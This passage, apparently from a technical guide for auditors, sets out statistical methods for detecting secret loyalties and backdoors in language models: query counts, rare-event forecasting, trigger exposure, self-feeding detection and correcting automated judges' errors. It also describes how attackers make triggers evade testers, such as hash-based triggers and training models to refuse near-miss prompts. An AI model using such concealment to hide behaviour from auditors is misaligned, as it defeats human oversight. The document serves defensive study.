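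An auditor who tests 100 candidates will want a much stricter threshold for each, such as 0.0005, to keep false alarms rare across the whole list. This raises z_α to 3.291. The table gives the result of the formula and, in brackets, the smallest number of questions that reaches 80% power when calculated exactly from the binomial distribution:

| True preference | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.0005 |
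|---|---|---|
| 65% | 67 (69) | 187 (188) |
| 60% | 153 (158) | 424 (425) |
| 55% | 617 (620) | 1,704 (1,707) |

The formula slightly overestimates the power because the bar has to be a whole number of picks. With 67 questions, the bar is 41 picks and the exact power is 78%. With 69 questions, the bar is 42 and the power is just over 80%. With 70 questions, the bar rises to 43 and the power falls back to 78%, so an auditor should calculate the exact power for the planned number of questions.

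The number of questions needed depends more on the size of the preference than on the threshold. Making the threshold a hundred times stricter nearly triples the number, while shrinking the preference from 15 points above chance to 5 multiplies it by about nine, because the number grows with the inverse square of the preference's distance from 50%.

At the stricter threshold, testing all 100 candidates takes about 19,000 questions to look for preferences of 65% and about 171,000 to look for preferences of 55%. If the auditor keeps to 100 questions per candidate, a candidate needs 67 picks to pass at the stricter threshold, up from 59. A real principal with a 60% preference then passes 9% of the time, down from 62%.

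An auditor who repeats questions needs more answers in total, because answers to the same question are correlated. If the auditor asks each question 20 times and the correlation is 0.258, as in *Who Gets Named*, about 3,660 answers to 183 questions give as much information as 620 independent answers.

An unknown baseline also increases the number of queries needed. If the auditor has to estimate the clean rate from a reference model instead of assuming it is 50%, detecting a difference between 55% and 50% at a threshold of 0.05 takes about 1,230 questions to each model. That is four times as many questions in total as when the rate is assumed, although pairing the answers question by question can reduce the number.

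Comparing rates of rare behaviours takes even more queries. Kaur estimates that showing a fall in a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% would take about 3,679 prompts for each of the two versions, with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes only 299 prompts, so a test large enough to bound one model's rate can be far too small to compare two models.

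### Why small searches exaggerate what they find

Candidates that pass a test with few questions tend to show a larger effect than they really have. Suppose the model picks a candidate 55% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the auditor asks 100 questions. The candidate passes only if the model picks it at least 59 times, which happens in 24% of audits. In those audits, the model picks it 61.4% of the time on average, so the average reported advantage over chance is 11.4 points, more than twice the true advantage of 5 points.

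The audits in which the same candidate got 52 or 55 picks would have offset this exaggeration, but they produce no finding. A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse if the number of questions stays the same. With a threshold of 67 picks, any report about this candidate would overstate its advantage at least threefold.

Asking more questions solves the problem by lowering the percentage of picks a candidate needs to pass. With 620 questions, a candidate needs 331 picks, or 53.4%. A candidate with a 55% preference usually scores above that, and its passing scores average 55.7%.

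An exaggerated estimate can make the follow-up too small. An auditor who assumes the true preference is 61.4% will calculate that about 117 new questions are enough to confirm it with 80% power. If the true preference is 55%, 117 questions have only a 28% chance of confirming it, and the auditor may dismiss a real effect as a false alarm. It is safer to choose the number of questions based on the smallest preference that would matter.

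Picking the top name from a long list also biases its score upwards. If all 100 candidates are clean and the tests are independent, the highest scorer will typically have about 62 picks out of 100. The auditor should therefore estimate the size of the effect from fresh questions, not from the answers used to pick the name.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

These calculations assume that all prompts of one kind produce the behaviour at the same rate. In practice, a few prompts may be far more likely than the rest to produce it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how bad the worst prompts would be in a much larger deployment.

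They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. A query that has never produced the behaviour can still have an elicitation probability of, say, 0.1%, and this is more informative than recording a miss. The forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
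3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The justification for the straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the far tail takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the form in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

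A test of the method used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Samples of at most 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

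The ten-score method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-score method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

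Most of these tests used the probability that the model assigned to a specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but which a black-box auditor cannot always see. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated the probabilities by sampling at least 100 responses to each query. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above 0.5.

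This kind of extrapolation assumes that the worst queries in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst queries in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A trigger can make the forecast wrong even when the two distributions match, because it works through a separate mechanism.

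Suppose one query in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the model shows the hidden behaviour on 70% of those queries and almost never on others. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no trigger. If it contains none, its ten highest scores reflect ordinary variation among untriggered queries, and a line fitted to them forecasts a low maximum score. But a deployment of 90,000 queries would contain about nine triggers and produce the behaviour about six times.

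Queries close to the trigger may not make the hidden behaviour any more likely. The German-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues built, for example, did not respond to a similar-looking string. Extrapolation only works if the probability rises gradually as queries approach the trigger. It therefore suits behaviours that become steadily more likely as queries become more provocative, which may be truer of a broad loyalty than a narrow one.

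### Estimating rare answers directly

A model can also show a behaviour only rarely on a fixed prompt, because its words are sampled at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

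Asking each prompt only once is not always best. If the behaviour depends mainly on the wording, new prompts are more useful than repeats. If it appears at random on prompts that already meet the activation condition, repeating those prompts will eventually reveal it. An auditor can collect a few answers per prompt in a pilot run, estimate the correlation between answers to the same prompt, and then decide whether to use repeats.

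Taking 10,000 samples per prompt requires a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create a copy that gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original to its probability under the copy. If the copy gives a particular harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each appearance counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original's rate. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

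A different approach breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be split into six stages, with one in ten of the cases that reach each stage passing it. Estimating six probabilities of one in ten is much easier than estimating one in a million directly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this idea to the internal activations of small models, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model but regularly shift effort to the half-written answers that seem, based on the model's internal representations, most likely to end in the rare event.

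In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply a technique from statistical physics to a small model trained on children's stories. They repeatedly cut a story off partway through, generate a new ending, and accept or reject it in a way that favours unusual stories. They then correct for this bias when estimating how rare such stories are.

These methods are of limited use for finding secret loyalties. Several need access to the model's internals, which a black-box auditor lacks. They also need a way to recognise the target event, but an auditor who doesn't know the principal cannot specify what a loyal answer looks like. Steering a model towards harmful answers in general would not necessarily make it favour one firm.

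*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that importance sampling and splitting into stages are designed to cause many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. It instead forecasts an AI agent's worst case in deployment from a small set of new tasks, so its forecasts also depend on a well-behaved tail.

### Empty tails

When an event is rare enough, an ordinary sample will almost certainly contain no instances, and the estimated rate will be exactly zero. According to Parulekar and Liu, specialised estimators that search for inputs leading to a rare output also often find none and return zero. Two standard measures of an estimator's error are undefined at zero, so the researchers designed one that gives such estimates a large but finite penalty.

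A series of zero results can be mistaken for a finding. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) made a software tool fail progressively less often and studied how three small models explained the failures. Mao expected the explanations to become longer as failures became more surprising, then to collapse once failures were very rare. At the three lowest failure rates, 0.1% to 0.01%, none of the 90 combinations of model and test condition produced an explanation of a real failure. On a graph, this looked like the predicted collapse.

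The models appeared to stop explaining failures because there were often none to explain. Each combination had only 50 trials, and at a failure rate of 0.1% the chance of no failures in 50 trials is 0.999^50, or 95%. At 0.01% it is 99.5%. Mao calls this the empty-tail artifact. When Mao reran the 90 combinations with one guaranteed failure in each, the models that had to explain failures immediately still wrote 17 to 19 words on average, compared with their peak of 28.

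A loyalty auditor could make the same mistake when testing how narrow an activation condition is. Suppose the auditor sends 50 prompts at each of several levels of specificity, and the behaviour appears at the broad levels but not at the narrowest. If only one prompt in 1,000 at the narrowest level meets the condition, the auditor will see nothing 95% of the time, even if the model always acts on its loyalty when the condition is met. Mao could count the failures in each cell and see that there were none to explain, but an auditor who doesn't know the activation condition cannot make that count. The auditor should at least report the number of answers and the 95% upper bound on the rate beside every zero. For 50 independent answers, that bound is 5.8%.

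## Triggers that test prompts almost never contain

A hidden behaviour can stay out of sight because the test prompts don't meet its activation condition, or because they do and the model answers normally anyway. How often prompts meet the condition (the exposure rate) and how often the model then shows the behaviour (the activation rate) together determine the hit rate, the probability that a single query reveals it:

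hit rate = exposure rate × activation rate

Suppose that one test prompt in 1,000 meets the condition, and that the model shows the behaviour on 70% of those prompts, as Lamerton and Roger's loyal models did. The hit rate is 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007. The zero-hit formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0007), so an auditor needs about 4,280 queries for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

The activation rate usually matters less than the exposure rate. Lamerton and Roger also trained a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which activated almost 100% of the time. Three loyal models they trained on data heavily diluted with ordinary conversations activated 55.5% to 64.5% of the time. If one prompt in 1,000 meets the condition, the number of queries needed varies only from about 3,000 to 5,400 across these activation rates. Exposure rates can differ by many orders of magnitude, from a password that no tester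 would type to a topic that comes up every day.

The exposure rate also depends on who writes the prompts. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows on nearly every trip. The exposure rate is therefore close to zero in testing and close to one in use.

### New prompts or repeated answers

An auditor can spend the same number of queries on many prompts or on several answers to each of fewer prompts. If an exposed prompt activates the behaviour at random 70% of the time, m answers to that prompt reveal it with probability 1 − 0.3^m. With one prompt in 1,000 exposed, a 95% chance of a hit takes:

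| Answers per prompt | Distinct prompts | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,279 | 4,279 |
| 2 | 3,291 | 6,582 |
| 3 | 3,078 | 9,234 |
| 10 | 2,995 | 29,950 |

Repeating prompts makes sense only if writing a prompt takes much more work than sending it. An auditor who sends 428 prompts ten times each, for 4,280 queries, has a 35% chance of a hit, because probably none of the 428 prompts is exposed.

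Repeating prompts wastes fewer samples when the activation rate is low. At a rate of 1%, ten answers to an exposed prompt reveal the behaviour 9.6% of the time, almost ten times as often as one answer. If the wording of an exposed prompt fully determines whether the behaviour appears, repeating it adds no information.

### What a black-box tester cannot learn

In a preprint, Srivastava derives limits on what any black-box tester can achieve. Srivastava writes ε for the exposure rate in testing, δ for the exposure rate in use, and L for the difference in average harm between prompts with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

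For passive testers, who draw their prompts at random, the proof compares two models. One is safe, and the other gives identical answers except when a prompt contains the trigger. The tester sends m prompts and then estimates how much harm the model will do in use. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the prompts contains the trigger, and the answers carry no information about which model produced them. The tester has to give the same estimate in both cases, although the true values differ by at least δL. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least δL/2 for one of the models. Srivastava concludes that no method can keep its expected error on both models below

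(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger appears in one in 1,000 test prompts but in half of the prompts in deployment, and always causes the maximum harm. After 100 queries, the bound is 0.11, while the unsafe model's true harm is 0.5. After 4,280 queries, the bound is below 0.002. The bound is therefore severe for small tests but almost disappears once a test is large enough that it probably included the trigger.

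The same reasoning gives the number of queries needed to meet the trigger at all. Since (1 − ε)^m is at most e^(−mε), the chance of missing the trigger is no more than an acceptable failure probability η after

m = ln(1/η) / ε

queries. With an exposure rate of 0.001, this comes to 2,996 queries for a 95% chance and 4,606 for 99%. Srivastava presents the formula as a requirement, but the proof only establishes that this many queries are enough. The exact minimum for 95% is 2,995, so the distinction has no practical importance for rare triggers. The formula also assumes that every exposed prompt activates the behaviour. When only a share c of them do, ε becomes cε, which is the hit rate, and dividing 2,996 by 0.7 gives 4,280 again.

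Srivastava constructs a trigger that gives no hints to an adaptive tester, who chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers. A hash function, a rule that scrambles its input, assigns every possible prompt a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the prompt is a trigger if its number is below ε. The numbers of the prompts already sent don't help predict the number of the next one, so each new prompt has probability ε of being a trigger, however the tester chose it. The chance that m prompts include a trigger is at most mε, which is 10% for 100 prompts at an exposure rate of 0.001. This bound holds on average over all such hash functions, so for every testing strategy there is some trigger that the strategy finds with probability at most mε.

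A trigger scattered at random among all prompts would on average be as rare in use as in testing, so it would do little harm. Srivastava's bound on the adaptive tester's error is therefore small, (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.0002 in the same example. The danger comes from an attacker who knows the trigger and can send it at will. Srivastava shows, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, that someone with a secret key could put the trigger into every prompt in use while no tester with realistic computing power could find it.

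These results depend on the model being indistinguishable from a safe one whenever the trigger is absent. They also concern the worst trigger an attacker could build, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. Srivastava leaves open whether an adaptive tester can do better against less extreme triggers.

### Triggers that leak

Triggers learned from examples are often less precise than a hash function. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports tests on two backdoored 7-billion-parameter models. The trigger worked almost equally well at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt, and trigger words other than those used in training also set off the behaviour. An auditor of such a model doesn't need to find the exact trigger, and the effective exposure rate is higher than the attacker intended.

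Attackers can reduce this leakage by training the model to refuse in cases that resemble the activation condition but don't meet it. Lamerton and Roger tested their 7B model on such cases in conversations about the right politician. It displayed the loyal behaviour 1.5% of the time with this training and 22% without it.

Near misses are useful to an auditor because they can be much more common than true exposures. Suppose that one test prompt in 1,000 meets the condition and another 10 in 1,000 nearly meet it. For a 95% chance of a hit, the auditor would need about 1,000 queries with the leakier model and about 3,500 with the more selective one, compared with 4,280 for a model that never leaks. The number of queries saved therefore depends on how carefully the attacker trained the model.

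### The case for a short list of principals

An auditor can also narrow the search by considering who would want a secret loyalty. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (The Substrate, 20 May 2026), Dave Banerjee argues that few people have both the motive and the means to install one. His list of about 25 high-priority principals consists of senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical employee with access to the training infrastructure brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. He calls either number "tractably small", in contrast to accidental misalignment, where a model's goals could go wrong in ways that nobody can list in advance.

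Srivastava's worst case assumes a tester with no useful idea of where the trigger lies, and a list of principals is such an idea. If naming the principal were the whole activation condition, and the model showed an unmistakable behaviour 70% of the time, three prompts per name would give a 97% chance of finding it. But the rest of the condition may be rare even among prompts with the right name. The next table gives the number of prompts needed for at least a 95% chance of a hit, depending on how many of the prompts that name the principal also meet the rest of the condition:

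| Share that meet the rest | Prompts per name | 25 names | 100 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 75 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 42 | 1,050 | 4,200 | 84,000 |
| 1% | 427 | 10,675 | 42,700 | 854,000 |

Both a longer list and ignorance of the scenario multiply the testing required. Banerjee expects the misbehaviour to be fairly specific and predictable, and the argument depends on "highly-realistic tests" of the scenarios where it would occur.

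Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that this condition is hard to meet. When they gave the auditor the principal's name but not the activation condition, their five prompting techniques produced two confirmed detections in 450 answers (0.4%) from the three models trained on diluted data. This is below the 0.7% hit rate in the last row of the table, even though these models acted on their loyalty in more than half of the conversations that met the activation condition. Two detections are too few for a precise estimate. But a list of names helps most with loyalties that activate broadly, and an auditor with a perfect list would probably have missed these loyalties without a good guess about the scenario.

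Some cases in Banerjee's essay fall outside the list. One is a model that drops its safeguards for anyone who enters a particular password. The trigger is an arbitrary string, so knowing who might benefit does not help an auditor guess it. Another is a model that constantly looks for chances to help its principal but acts only when it is unlikely to be caught. Almost any prompt about the principal could expose this loyalty, but the activation rate in a test could be close to zero.

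### Letting the model write the prompts

A model may also reveal its trigger because it has learned to produce text like its training data. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method they call self-feeding. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then repeatedly sends the model's latest answer back as the next prompt. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the model sees only its latest answer.

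The experiment used six open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, each trained on 2,000 examples. Of these examples, 1,600 paired a suspicious request, such as one for login credentials, with an answer naming a type of attack. The tester built a chain of up to ten steps from each of 20 ordinary prompts, stopping early if an attack name appeared. The comparison method sent each of the same 20 prompts ten times. Each method therefore used at most 200 queries per model.

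| | Self-feeding | Repeating the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the backdoored models | 1,067 | 1,200 |
| Starting prompts that led to a hit | 23 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Backdoored models with at least one hit | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Repetition, the comparison method, found only one backdoor, using a prompt about lost credentials that already resembled the trigger and set off the model all ten times. Self-feeding found that backdoor and four others, and neither method found the sixth. A sign test on the four models where the methods differed gives a p-value of 0.06. One of those four detections is doubtful, because self-feeding produced one hit on the backdoored Llama model and two false hits on the clean version.

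Repeating a prompt is a weak baseline because it cannot raise the exposure rate. A tester with 200 queries could instead send 200 different ordinary prompts, but Hasan and Hossain did not try this. Their results show that changing the input helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from feeding answers back.

The transcripts offer an explanation for why the loop raised the exposure rate. In one chain that began with a question about the programming language Python, the model's answers shrank to short offers of help. At step 8 the model wrote a request for database credentials, and when the tester sent this back, the backdoor activated at step 9. Placing the model's answer where a user's message normally goes had led it to write like a user, and 80% of the user messages in its training data were triggers. The loop was therefore drawing prompts from the attacker's own examples, which a hash-based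 trigger would not allow.

Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that realistic attacks poison only 1–3% of the training data and that they have not tested the method at such rates. Even heavy poisoning may not make the behaviour detectable. About 65% of Lamerton and Roger's main training data was poisoned, but having the model write both sides of a conversation revealed nothing without the principal's name.

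Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner uses the same idea with more access to the model. It collects text that the model writes without a prompt, looks for recurring strings that may come from memorised poisoned examples, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and internal attention patterns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, but warns that it may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

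*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the behaviour because it lacked the obsessive tone. Since none of the 512 texts truly exposed the backdoor, the 95% upper bound on the exposure rate is 0.58%. The actual rate could be several times higher than one in 1,000, or far lower.

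## False alarms from automated judges and from clean models

A search can produce tens of thousands of answers, far more than people can read. Auditors therefore often have a second language model, called a judge, read the answers and flag those that show the hidden behaviour. The judge flags some ordinary answers by mistake and misses some that show the behaviour. Both errors change the rates that auditors compare, but auditors can correct the rates if they know how often each error occurs.

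### From flags to the true rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of answers with the behaviour that it flags. Its specificity is the share of answers without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged, so its false-positive rate is 1 minus its specificity. If a share p of all answers really shows the behaviour, the judge flags a share

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 95% and the true rate is 10%. The judge then flags 9% of all answers correctly and 4.5% by mistake, or 13.5% in total. Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

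p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10%, which is the true rate. If the judge flags fewer than 5% of the answers, the correction gives a negative number. The true rate is then probably close to zero, or the specificity estimate is too low. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags loyal and ordinary answers equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate.

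The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation set, a sample of answers that people have labelled by hand. If n is the number of answers the judge has read, and the validation set contains n₁ answers with the behaviour and n₀ without it, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)

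where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. With 1,000 judged answers and 50 hand-labelled answers of each kind, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, which is large for a rate of 10%. If the auditor knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would be 1.3 points.

Judging more answers barely helps, because the standard error cannot fall below 3.3 points without more hand labels. Labelling another 450 answers without the behaviour reduces it to 1.7 points. When a behaviour is rare, nearly all answers lack it, so a small error in the specificity matters much more than a similar error in the sensitivity.

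### What fifty hand labels can show

Lamerton and Roger used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether their models had acted on their loyalty. The judge labelled each turn, and one flagged turn was enough to count the whole conversation as loyal. This rule makes false positives more likely in longer conversations. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of turns, independently of one another, it would wrongly flag 9.6% of ten-turn conversations.

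To validate the judge, the researchers labelled 50 conversations by hand, 30 that the judge had flagged and 20 that it had not. They agreed with all 20 decisions not to flag and with 25 of the flags; the other five were false positives. The 90% agreement doesn't show how accurate the judge would be on ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose how many flagged and unflagged conversations to include.

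These figures are not sensitivity and specificity, which start from the true label instead of the judge's. They lead to a different correction:

p = q × (share of flags that are right) + (1 − q) × (share of non-flags that are wrong)

The judge flagged about 70% of the conversations that met the activation condition, and 12 of the 14 flags the researchers checked were correct. If those flags were typical, the true activation rate was closer to 60%. With only 14 flags checked, anything from 42% to 67% is plausible, even assuming the judge missed no activations. It may have missed some, since the researchers checked only eight unflagged conversations of this kind.

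The judge did worst in conversations about other politicians, where 7 of the 10 flags checked were right. Most of the flags in this group came from the less selective 7-billion-parameter model, which the judge flagged in 19 of 100 such conversations. Lamerton and Roger estimate that the real number is closer to 13, but because only ten flags were checked, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 17.

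If 13 is right, the judge wrongly flagged 6 of the 87 conversations in which this model did not act on a loyalty, a false-positive rate of about 7%. For the three main models, it flagged only 1 of 300 conversations about other politicians, rightly or wrongly. A judge's error rate may therefore differ greatly between models, so the auditor should label some answers from every model in the comparison.

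A judge can also fail to give a label. In this study, the judge persistently refused to score 0.8% of turns because of content moderation, and 83% of those refusals came in conversations where the loyalty was supposed to appear. The researchers calculate that the refusals could have lowered the measured activation rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. An auditor who counts unscored turns as ordinary answers will miss the behaviour most often where it is most extreme.

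For the five prompting techniques, Lamerton and Roger gave the judge stricter instructions. They warned it that models under pressure often invent hidden loyalties, and told it to flag an answer only if it revealed the right principal, activation condition and behaviour. Still, only 71 of the 106 flags were correct. The researchers removed the false positives by hand, but this cannot recover answers that the judge should have flagged and didn't, so an auditor should also read a random sample of unflagged answers.

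### Errors that depend on the name

If a judge is equally accurate for the candidate and the control, its errors cannot create a difference between them. They multiply the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 in the example above, so a real gap of 10 points would appear as 8.5.

If a judge's error rates differ between names, a model with no loyalty can appear to have one. Suppose a model shows the behaviour in 10% of its answers about either of two firms, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% for both. Its false-positive rate is 5% for the control but 12% for the candidate, perhaps because the judge associates the candidate with past scandals. The judge will then flag 13.5% of answers about the control and 19.8% of answers about the candidate. With 1,000 answers per firm, this difference has a p-value below 0.001, and collecting more answers would make the false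 finding look stronger.

The difference of differences removes most of this bias, because the judge treats the candidate's name the same way in the reference model's answers. If the suspect and the reference behave alike, the errors cancel completely. If the suspect's rate is 10 points higher than the reference's for both firms, the judge's unequal errors leave a spurious difference of only 0.7 points. But errors that depend on how a particular model writes about a particular firm do not cancel.

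Blinding the judge prevents it from reacting to the names. Before the judge reads an answer, the auditor replaces the name in the prompt and the answer with a neutral label, such as "Firm X", using the same label for the candidate and the control. The auditor also removes details that would identify the firm, such as its products or headquarters, and shuffles the answers from both models together. The judge can still decide whether an answer favours Firm X, but cannot tell whether Firm X is the suspected principal.

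The auditor can test the blinding by asking another model to guess which firm each answer is about. If the guesses are better than chance, some identifying details remain. To measure the bias, the auditor can show an unblinded judge the same answers twice, once with each name, and count how often the verdict changes in each direction. The two counts should be about equal for an unbiased judge.

Blinding the judge to firms' names does not help if texts about one firm are harder to judge. A clean model may have learned to describe a famous firm in the language of its advertisements, and the judge may wrongly label that tone as favouritism. To find such errors, the auditor needs a separate set of hand-labelled texts for each firm.

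### The share of flags that are right

A judge or test with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. If a share π of all cases is affected, the share of flags that are right, called the precision, is

sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)]

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a hidden loyalty, and a test detects 80% of affected models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 are affected, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged models, or 1.6%, have a hidden loyalty.

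Such a flag makes a loyalty 16 times as likely as before, which justifies another test but not an accusation. If the flagged models took a second test with the same error rates, about 20% of those flagged again would be affected. After a third test, about 80% of those flagged all three times would be. These figures hold only if the errors in each test are independent. A judge that rereads the same answers would mostly repeat its earlier mistakes, so the auditor needs fresh answers and preferably a different judge.

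A single test would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08% for half of its flags to be right. A rate this low is hard to establish, because ruling out a higher rate with the zero-hit formula requires more than 3,700 clean cases with no false alarms.

### A test of language-model judges

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how well judges recognise hidden intentions, their term for covert agendas in a model's answers. They defined ten categories, including political manipulation, insecure code and commercial manipulation. In one scenario, a model promoted Mercedes whenever a user asked about cars.

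The researchers wrote instructions that made two small models show each intention on certain topics and answer normally on others. This gave them 400 answers per category, half of them manipulative. The manipulation was overt and each answer stood alone, so the task should have been easier than finding a subtle loyalty.

Ten language models then judged the answers in two settings. In the category-specific setting, the judge received a description of the manipulation to look for. In the category-agnostic setting, it had to decide whether an answer contained any hidden intention, without being told what kinds to expect. The researchers later added a newer judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

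With equal numbers of manipulative and ordinary answers, the best judges looked good. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary answers and missed 12% of manipulative ones when it knew the category, so about 90% of its flags were right. Srivastav and colleagues then used the precision formula to calculate what would happen if manipulation were rarer. They varied its prevalence for judges that knew the category, and examined prevalences of 10%, 1% and 0.1% for those that did not. The precision figures in the next table follow from applying the formula to the judges' average error rates:

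| Judge and setting | False positives | Misses | Flags right at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, category known | 10% | 12% | 49% | 8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, category unknown | 19% | 20% | 32% | 4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4, category unknown | 10% | 27% | 45% | 7% | 0.7% |
| o3, category unknown | 3% | 52% | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, category unknown | 66% | 2% | 14% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

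OpenAI's o3 had the highest precision in the table but missed more than half of the manipulative answers. Claude Opus 4 missed almost none but flagged two-thirds of the ordinary answers. Neither newer models nor models trained to reason before answering were consistently better. In its reasoning, the judge QwQ-32B often explained away manipulative answers as harmless.

When GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and o3 acted as judges and received all ten definitions of what to look for at once, they missed fewer manipulative answers than with no definitions, but their false-positive rates rose by about 10 percentage points each. A longer list gives a judge more suspicious patterns that an ordinary answer can seem to match.

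Commercial manipulation, the category closest to a secret loyalty to a firm, was among the harder ones to detect. Even when GPT-4.1 was told to look for covert promotion, it missed 32% of cases and wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary answers. If 1% of answers contained such promotion, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. It did much better on political manipulation, missing 2% of cases and wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary answers, but the models in that category were instructed to promote openly extremist views.

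Some of these apparent errors may be due to wrong labels. Three people checked a tenth of the answers, and in two categories their majority verdict differed from the official label 12.5% of the time. An answer could also contain a different manipulation from the intended one, in which case a correct flag counted as a false positive. The low-prevalence figures were calculated rather than measured, assuming that a judge would flag ordinary answers in real use as often as it did in the experiment.

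GPT-4.1 made no errors in recognising answers that invented a social consensus, with phrases such as "most people think". But the test for that category included only 200 ordinary answers, so the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate and a prevalence of 0.1%, only about 6% of its flags would be right.

### What judge errors cost a search

An auditor who compares flag rates between a candidate name and a control name can tolerate some false positives, because they occur for both. But they add noise, which makes rare behaviours much harder to detect. Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 1% of its answers about the candidate and never in its answers about the control. With a judge that made no errors, 161 answers about the candidate would give an 80% chance of at least one hit. A judge as accurate as GPT-4.1 with a known category would flag 10.8% of the answers about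 the candidate and 10% of those about the control. Detecting that difference with 80% power, at a significance threshold of 0.05, takes about 19,000 answers for each name.

Having a person read the flagged answers takes far less work. With the same judge, 183 answers about the candidate give an 80% chance that the judge flags at least one loyal answer. The judge would flag about 20 of the 183, and a person could read those in an hour. This works only if the reader can recognise the behaviour in a single answer. An auditor cannot confirm a slight preference for one firm's bids by reading one recommendation, and has to compare rates instead.

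### Setting a threshold on clean models

Clean models can also cause false alarms, because they favour some names over others even without a hidden behaviour. In the running example, twelve names over the bar of 59 picks would be strong evidence against a model if clean models picked every candidate half the time and the tests were independent. Instead of relying on those assumptions, the auditor can run the whole search on several clean models, count the names over the bar for each, and check whether the suspect model's count is unusually high. Using the same judge for every model also accounts for its usual errors in the comparison.

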